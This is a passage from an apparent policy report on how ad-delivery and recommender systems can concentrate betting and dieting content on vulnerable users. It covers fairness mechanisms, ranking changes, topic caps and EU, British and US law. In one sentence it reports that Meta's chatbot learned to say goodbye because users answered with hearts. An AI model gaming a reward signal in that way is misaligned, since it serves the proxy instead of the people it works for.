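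The settlement's rules allow this. They measure variance in impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance if the eligible audience were half men and half women. They also give small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so a company could leave most impressions uncorrected by exempting the largest 19% of its ads from the race target. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, but they found that VRS had much less effect on the hair product ad when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, where Meta has no legal target to meet.

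They also tried a simpler method, budget splitting. Instead of one $20 campaign, they ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than VRS did. The extra cost of VRS therefore comes at least partly from how Meta built it.

Budget splitting requires knowing which group people belong to, and it can exclude those whose group is unknown. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Google labels users as male, female or unknown. An advertiser can add unknown users to a campaign but can't target them alone. Splitting the budget between men and women would exclude unknown users from a public service, and earlier research suggests that they are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

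The researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and users of unknown gender. The second pair grouped the users of unknown gender with women instead. The results below are for the version that aimed for clicks, and the percentages exclude users of unknown gender.

| Campaign | Men's share of spending | Men's share of impressions |
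|---|---|---|
| Original, open to everyone | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Split, with unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Split, without unknown users | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Including unknown users evened out the spending somewhat but hardly changed who saw the ads. Narrower targeting made each impression cost more, so even the mixed campaigns were more expensive than the original. Some of the difference could be seasonal, because the original ran in 2024 and the split campaigns ran for six weeks in early 2025.

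### Why equal shares are the wrong goal for betting ads

VRS tries to give each group its proportional share of something useful. With betting ads, the aim is to show fewer to people with a gambling disorder, but even if VRS worked perfectly, it would still give them a full share of those ads.

People with a gambling disorder might even get a larger share of betting ads than their share of eligible users, because the eligible ratio counts impressions. Suppose 1% of eligible users have a gambling disorder and, because they are online more, each sees three times as many ads as other users. Their eligible ratio is 3 / (3 + 99), or about 3%, so VRS would aim to give them that share of the betting ads.

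The limits are also far too loose for a small group. If people with a disorder have an eligible ratio of 1% and receive 11% of a betting ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so the ad meets the 10% limit even though the group gets eleven times its share.

On the other hand, the main drawbacks of VRS are that ads reach fewer people and cost more. These would do little harm in the case of betting ads, since a regulator would probably welcome both.

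The harder problem is identifying vulnerable users in the first place. Meta can ask people their gender and estimate their race from public statistics, but it has no comparable source for gambling disorders. VRS offers a partial solution, because its controller needs only group totals and an embedding. A platform could train a similar controller with volunteers who have a diagnosis, then lower the bids of betting ads for users with similar embeddings. But the platform would then have a score for how closely each user resembles a compulsive gambler, which would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them bets.

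Platforms could stop personalising the action rate, a remedy that needs no label. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. A platform could turn off these predictions for all betting ads. In the earlier auction example, a betting company bids $50 for a new depositor, and the chance of a deposit is 1 in 10,000 for one user and 1 in 500 for another. If one user in 50 has the higher chance, the average is 0.0138%, and the betting ad is worth 0.69 cents for every user. It then loses every auction to the two-cent shoe ad unless the company bids more than about $145.

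This removes the system's reason to prefer the second user. The betting company pays more for each deposit, and the platform loses its most profitable betting impressions. People whom shops bid little to reach would still see more betting ads than others, because the betting company could still outbid those shops cheaply.

A flat penalty on bids would be easier to introduce, but it could concentrate the remaining ads on the users who respond most, as in the scam ad example.

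### Changing the objective

A company can change the weights in a feed's ranking formula so that watch time counts for less and users' own judgments count for more. In a made-up example, someone who lingers on dieting videos has a 60% chance of watching the next one to the end, but only a 20% chance of saying in a survey that it was worth their time. For a cooking video, the chances are 40% and 50%. The dieting video ranks higher if only watching counts (0.60 to 0.40), but the cooking video ranks higher if both predictions have equal weight (0.45 to 0.40).

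Few people answer surveys, so the platform has to predict most of the answers from behaviour. The answers can also mislead, since someone with anorexia may sincerely say that a video about fasting was worth watching. Optimizing for explicit approval doesn't prevent odd side effects either. Meta found that its chatbot had learned to say goodbye because users responded with hearts.

Some field evidence suggests that engagement and satisfaction differ. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. Users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement-based ranking selected for them. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content but may have reduced contact with opposing views. The researchers calculated this ranking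 from the survey answers and did not run it as a live feed, so its effect on how much people use the site is unknown.

Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one is a blunter change, and it clearly reduces use. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so removing the ranking had a downside for users as well as for Meta.

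Companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid that loss. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* that Meta says people are spending more time on Instagram because the company has become better at predicting what they will watch.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a different change in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They use past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations, which lets a company estimate a new recommender's influence before releasing it. Training can then penalise unwanted influence. In simplified form:

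reward = predicted engagement − λ × distance from a safe baseline

The baseline might be how a user's preferences would develop without the recommender's interference. In simulations, recommenders that stayed close to such a baseline avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

This could help prevent a recommender from creating a vulnerability. It would do much less for someone who already gambles compulsively, because the baseline would include the compulsion. A feed full of betting content might leave that person's preferences unchanged and so incur no penalty.

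### Capping and spacing topics

A platform can cap a topic without diagnosing users or modeling their preferences. Suppose it allows at most three dieting posts in a 100-post session. A user who would have seen twelve now sees three, and a user who would have seen one notices no difference. The cap affects only people whose feeds had become concentrated on the topic, whatever the reason.

Instagram began testing something similar for teenagers in 2026. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) describes a feature that adds variety and helps prevent teenagers from seeing certain types of content repeatedly. According to SecurityBrief US, the feature covers posts about nutrition, weightlifting and coping with anxiety. Manila Bulletin (2026) describes it as a limit on how much of one category a teenager sees in a session.

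Such posts can be useful to a nutrition student or someone looking for support, who would see fewer of them under a cap. A cap also works only if the system recognises the topic, and Meta's screening tools missed nearly all the sensitive content in its own study of teenagers. A per-session limit resets each session, so someone who opens the app ten times a day gets ten allowances.

A cap would also do little about the most dangerous posts. Videos promoting eating disorders made up only 0.3% of the typical patient's TikTok feed, so a limit of three per 100 would almost never affect them. The platform would have to remove them instead.

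Many systems space topics out with a softer rule that lowers a post's score for each recent post on the same subject. Suppose dieting posts start with a score of 0.90 for two users, and each one shown lowers the next one's score by 0.10. The first user's other posts score 0.75, so the feed changes subject after two dieting posts. The second user's other posts score only 0.35, so the feed shows six dieting posts before changing subject. The softer rule therefore restricts dieting posts least for the user most drawn to them, whereas a fixed cap applies the same limit to both users.

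Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tested re-ranking for diversity on simulated users. They first fitted a formula from the economics of addiction to real viewing records, including those of 10,000 volunteers:

appeal of a video = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is based on the time spent on the current video, and T on the time already spent watching in the session. If w is positive, earlier viewing makes further viewing more appealing, which the researchers treat as a sign of addiction. In the volunteers' data, the appeal peaked after an average of 6.7 minutes.

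Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate the viewers and gave it sessions reordered to move less popular videos up and balance the categories. The peak came after about 2.3 minutes, and w became negative.

Xu and colleagues inferred appeal from predicted clicks and the proportion of each video watched. These don't measure clinical addiction, and the simulated viewers may simply have found the less popular videos dull. The researchers also used the same formula to train the simulator and to judge the result. They note that a platform could use their simulator for the opposite purpose, to schedule videos so that adults keep returning without burning out.

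Real users can also react in ways a simulation would miss. In Luo and colleagues' field experiment, a platform promoted videos urging people to rest, and late-night use rose.

Time limits are simpler but don't change what is in the feed. In August 2026, a US court approved a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, in which Meta denied liability. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* that the settlement gave the company six months to introduce the two-hour limit, lock teenagers out overnight and hide like counts by default. A teenager who goes from four hours a day to two may see half as many dieting videos, but those videos could still make up the same share of the feed.

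### User controls and self-exclusion

Instagram has also started to let teenagers in the United States, and nobody else, opt out of its algorithm (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). This is the first part of the settlement to take effect (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). In *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (2026), Stonelake, a former Meta director, describes the agreed change as a choice of a chronological feed. Such a feed would stop the ranking from responding to a teenager's pauses, but teenagers who follow dieting accounts would still see those accounts' posts.

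Few people may use a limit that they have to turn on themselves. At the trial that preceded the settlement, a former Meta data scientist testified that only 0.18% of teenage users had turned on Instagram's Take a Break reminder in the first half of 2022, according to Novaknown's *Instagram's Teen 'Break' Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026). By contrast, SecurityBrief US reports that nine in ten teenagers kept the stricter content setting that Meta had turned on for them. They need a parent's permission to leave it, so the figure doesn't show that they like the setting, but it does show how much the default affects use.

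People who do use a control may find that it has little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation analysed YouTube recommendations donated by more than 20,000 users. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations compared with a control group, and "don't recommend channel" prevented only 43%. In June 2026, Instagram began testing a more direct control that lets people choose the types of content they want, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026).

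A control that users can reverse at any moment is of limited help against a compulsion. Self-exclusion from gambling addresses this because the block usually lasts for a fixed period. A platform could offer a similar block on betting ads. Users would voluntarily supply the missing label, and the block would stay in place even when they wanted to gamble.

To work, the block would have to override the interest labels that Facebook assigns and the customer lists that bookmakers upload, both of which affected the Australians who were trying to gamble less. It would also have to cover close substitutes, such as prize draws and speculative trading apps, or the delivery system might learn that blocked users respond to those. Many people with a gambling problem never exclude themselves, so the platform would still need default protections for them. It would also need to secure the list of people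 who do exclude themselves, since an unlicensed casino could use it to find customers.

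## What the law requires when nobody intended the targeting

Suppose a delivery system has learned to concentrate betting ads on compulsive gamblers, although neither the platform nor the betting company asked for this. Some legal rules require intent or knowledge on the company's part. Others depend on the data it used or the effect on users. Intent matters less than one might expect, especially in the European Union, but the rules that don't require it are hard to enforce for other reasons.

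### Effect: the ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on emergent targeting. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting their behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would have to establish each part of the ban:

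| Element | The betting ads |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Easy to show, since the Act's definition includes systems that infer recommendations from data |
| A vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Arguable for a gambling disorder |
| Exploitation of that vulnerability | Disputable if nobody knew of the pattern |
| Material distortion of behaviour, as an aim or an effect | Requires evidence of what the gamblers would have done without the ads |
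| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Plausible if the ads lead to heavy losses |

The Act covers a narrow list of vulnerabilities. For disability, it borrows a definition from EU accessibility law, which requires a long-term impairment that may hinder someone's participation in society. A severe gambling disorder or long-standing anorexia might qualify, but short-term distress would not. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept some temporary situations, such as unemployment or heavy debt, as social or economic vulnerabilities. They exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. A compulsive gambler in serious debt might therefore have protection that an equally compulsive gambler with savings lacks.

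The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the company need not have intended significant harm either. But the company's state of mind may still matter in deciding whether a system "exploits" a vulnerability. Under the guidelines, a system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, but it may if the company knows about the problem, foresees significant harm and fails to correct it.

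On that reading, a pattern could escape the ban if nobody has noticed it, but probably not if staff have written it down. Meta's staff had recorded that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. But the Act's list doesn't include being easy to deceive, so a case about those ads would have to concern people who were also old, disabled or poor. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU Court of Justice could read "exploits" more broadly.

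In a neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques, the Act describes distortion as leading people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so material distortion may be hard to show for a gambler who would have opened the betting app anyway. A platform could also cite the recital's statement that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

A lift test would answer much of this. In the earlier example, a betting campaign cost people with a gambling disorder an extra $90 a month, or $1,080 a year, which could well count as significant harm to someone on a low income. A recommender could therefore fall under the ban, but a regulator would find this easier to prove against a company that had run a lift test and ignored the result than against one that had never run one.

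### Data: when a guess counts as health information

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing anyone ads based on profiling that uses "special categories" of personal data. These categories, which are listed in EU privacy law, include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. Privacy law lets companies process such data with a person's explicit consent, but Article 26(3) has no exception for consent. Under Article 28(2), a platform may not profile a user for ads at all if it knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor.

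Neither provision requires a harmful aim or a harmful result. But both apply only to ads, so a platform may still use profiling to choose the ordinary videos in a feed. The list of special categories also omits debt, loneliness and gullibility. It does include health, which raises the question of whether a platform uses health data when its model has merely learned to predict who gambles compulsively.

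Three rulings by the EU Court of Justice make it hard to answer that only a recorded diagnosis counts.

- In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their partners, whose names then appeared online. It held that publishing a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and so involves sensitive data.
- In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that records of visits to websites or apps can be sensitive if they allow such information to be revealed. It made no difference whether the information was correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
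- In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine is only probably for the person who ordered it.

So a platform could not defend itself by saying that it never meant to learn about anyone's health or that its guess was uncertain. But the court's 2024 ruling sets no probability threshold above which an inference counts as health data, and in the earlier betting example the probability of compulsion rose from 17% after one click to 95% after three.

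A trait held only in an embedding is a harder case. The rulings concerned facts a person could read and interpret, such as a partner's name or an order for medicine. A reader can't learn anything about gambling from a list of 72 numbers until someone trains a probe on people with known diagnoses. If information counted as sensitive data whenever a probe could partly recover it, nearly every user embedding would contain sensitive data, and Article 26(3) would forbid most personalised advertising. EU lawmakers probably didn't intend that, because they wrote a separate, much wider ban for minors.

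On the other hand, the system can act on the numbers without anyone reading them. If the court considered only what employees could see, a company could avoid the rule by replacing every readable label with an embedding. That would be hard to reconcile with the court's 2023 ruling, which disregarded the company's purpose.

No court appears to have decided the point. One workable test would be whether the information affects who gets the ads. Engineers could check this by removing the information from the embedding, as described earlier. If betting ads then moved down the ranking for people with a gambling disorder, that would be evidence that the platform was using the information, whatever form it took.

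### Risk: a duty to find out

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, deal more directly with companies that don't know about a harm. Article 34 requires these companies to assess serious risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, including risks to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. A company can breach these duties by failing to investigate, so not knowing about a harmful pattern may be evidence against it.

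TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how little detail a company can give. According to Isola, TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which covers long sessions, repeated exposure to similar videos and comparison with other people. It rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", which avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. The assessment didn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. It supported the lower rating by citing removals of videos that break the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola points out, you can't tell from removals whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

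#### The February finding: addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists signs of compulsive use that TikTok disregarded in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could have examined both without asking anyone about their health.

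The Commission also thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took parents too much time and skill to use. It wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok rejected the assessment as completely false, according to Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*.

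#### The November finding: more of the same

The European Commission's finding of 6 November 2026 concerns the recommender itself and how it repeats videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. Officials told Martin they had deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. They had analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and had also examined TikTok's internal documents and data.

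They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok can examine the evidence in the case file, but independent researchers can't yet check how strong it is.

In this case, ordinary interest matching can breach TikTok's duties if it creates a foreseeable risk that the company failed to assess or reduce. The Commission doesn't need to prove that the system recognises depressed users or treats them differently from people who like cooking. A final decision against TikTok would therefore provide little evidence on the hardest question in the research, whether the feed responds to the vulnerability itself.

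According to The Brussels Times, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly.

Dropping viewing time as a signal is the most radical of these changes. It would affect people who pause on dieting videos they never asked for, and the TikTok records of people with eating disorders suggest that passive signals like this matter. It would do less about videos people search for or accounts they follow.

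Much also depends on what "signal" covers. A recommender can use viewing time both as an input for judging what a person likes and as a target it is trained to increase. If TikTok removed only the input, the system could still learn which likes, searches and comments predict long viewing. If TikTok removed the target too, the system would no longer be trained directly to favour videos that people can't stop watching, though it might still favour ones that provoke comments.

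TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). TikTok can now reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Both findings were still preliminary in early December 2026. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the November finding is the fifth against TikTok, which has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

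#### Access for researchers

Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks, which could produce evidence independent of the company and the Commission. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. For example, a university team could recruit people with and without a gambling disorder and, with their consent, ask a platform for the ads each person saw and the scores used to select them.

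Platforms can ask for changes to a request on grounds of security or trade secrets, and they may well do so when asked for ranking scores. They have also resisted easier requests, such as those for public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to such data.

### What the EU's new proposals would add

Children already have some extra protection. Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which run to more than 60 pages, include advice on adapting recommenders to reduce children's exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). But Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

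The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would turn much of this into firm rules. According to Dreyer, it would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account independently and add a long list of design requirements. Martin reports that it would also ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals, and that officials said their TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

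The word "solely" could matter a lot. In the earlier ranking example, the dieting video led on predicted viewing (60% to 40%) and the cooking video led on predicted survey answers (50% to 20%). If a platform gave the survey 1% of the weight, it would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the dieting video would still win by 0.596 to 0.401. The cooking video would rank first only if the survey had more than 40% of the weight.

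The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would also cover adults. It would rewrite EU consumer law, which already protects groups whose vulnerability a business could reasonably be expected to foresee. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a broader definition of vulnerability that includes any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A gambling disorder could fit that definition more easily than the AI Act's list.

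The proposal would also extend the ban on ads based on sensitive data from platforms to other businesses. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a more general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which would have been the part most relevant to emergent targeting. According to the blog, the proposal's article on advertising doesn't contain such a ban. The proposal does restrict harmful personalised prices for vulnerable consumers, if the business knows with reasonable certainty that they are vulnerable.

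Businesses would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. This partly answers the objection in CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published before the proposal, that special rules on vulnerability would be redundant and would reduce people's privacy. But a betting company that avoids looking for signs of a disorder would also avoid the certainty that triggers the rule on prices.

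The proposal's approach to compulsive use doesn't require the company to identify anyone. Isola expected it to give consumers effective controls to disable features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes an off switch for addictive features. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the ideas but questions the proposal's scope and coherence. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change both texts.

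### Product rules: gambling ads in Ireland and Britain

A law can also restrict a risky product for everyone, so regulators don't have to prove how an algorithm chose its audience. Ireland's Gambling Regulation Act 2024, which the country is phasing in, will forbid gambling ads on social media unless the user has opted in. The rule applies regardless of what the bookmaker intended or what the platform's embedding contains.

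It should reduce exposure a great deal, but the people who opt in will not be typical. As a made-up example, suppose 2% of users gamble compulsively, and 30% of them opt in, compared with 3% of everyone else. Only 3.5% of users would then be eligible to see the ads:

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0354

Of these, 17% would be compulsive gamblers. Seven in ten compulsive gamblers would stop seeing the ads, but the remaining audience would have more than eight times the usual share of compulsive gamblers, and the delivery system could still favour those most likely to deposit. An opt-in therefore works best with a limit on delivery, or with an exclusion register that overrides the opt-in. The Irish law also provides for a national exclusion register.

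Britain puts more of the duty on bookmakers. Since May 2025 customers have had to opt in to direct marketing separately for each type of gambling and each channel, such as email or text. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, also requires online operators to stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm. This requirement is separate from the question of consent in the Sky Bet case, where the Court of Appeal held that a gambler's vulnerability was irrelevant to whether he had agreed to marketing.

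The rule on indicators of harm requires a bookmaker to watch for them, so the bookmaker can't use ignorance as an excuse. But it has betting records only for its own customers, so it has no record to check when a social media platform shows its ad to a compulsive gambler who has never opened a betting account with it.

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates feeds mainly to protect children. Since July 2025, codes from the regulator Ofcom have required platforms to configure their recommenders to keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Whether a post must be kept out depends mainly on what it contains. The European case against TikTok concerns videos that seem harmless one at a time, which are harder to regulate post by post. The Molly Rose Foundation's surveys before and after the British change suggest that filtering hasn't yet solved even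 the narrower problem of keeping individually harmful posts out of children's feeds.

### Lawsuits over design in the United States

American plaintiffs have relied mostly on general law about negligence, product safety and deception. A company can be negligent without intending harm if it failed to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it should have foreseen. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child.

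The main obstacle to suing a platform is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for publishing what other people post. Plaintiffs therefore try to sue over a platform's design instead of its content, but a recommender involves both. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, let claims proceed over features such as weak parental controls. But she held that Section 230 barred design claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement, which left the part of a platform most likely to learn emergent targeting among the hardest to challenge.

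Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their feeds recommend. In 2024 one held that it didn't protect TikTok's recommendation of a choking challenge to a ten-year-old, because the recommendation was the company's own speech. In 2025 another held that it protected Facebook's ranking of posts, because ranking was part of publishing them. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter, the same claim about a feed could succeed in one part of the country and fail in another.

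Deception claims avoid some of the difficulty because they concern what a company told the public. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* describes the states' trial against Meta as being over whether the company hid or downplayed harm to minors. Meta's knowledge is central to such a case, so a pattern the company had never detected would be of little use to the states. An internal study like the one on teenagers' body image could be very damaging.

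The Oakland trial ended without a verdict when the two sides settled on 26 August 2026. Reports of the maximum payment range from $16.8 billion, based on court records (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*), to $18 billion (Holt, 2026, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*). Law360 gives $17.1 billion. The court approved the settlement the same month, and Meta has begun to carry it out.

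The settlement term most relevant to emergent targeting gives teenagers the right to opt out of the algorithm, but adults keep the existing feed. Because Meta denied liability and no jury reached a verdict, the settlement sets no precedent on whether a company is liable for targeting that its system learned by itself.
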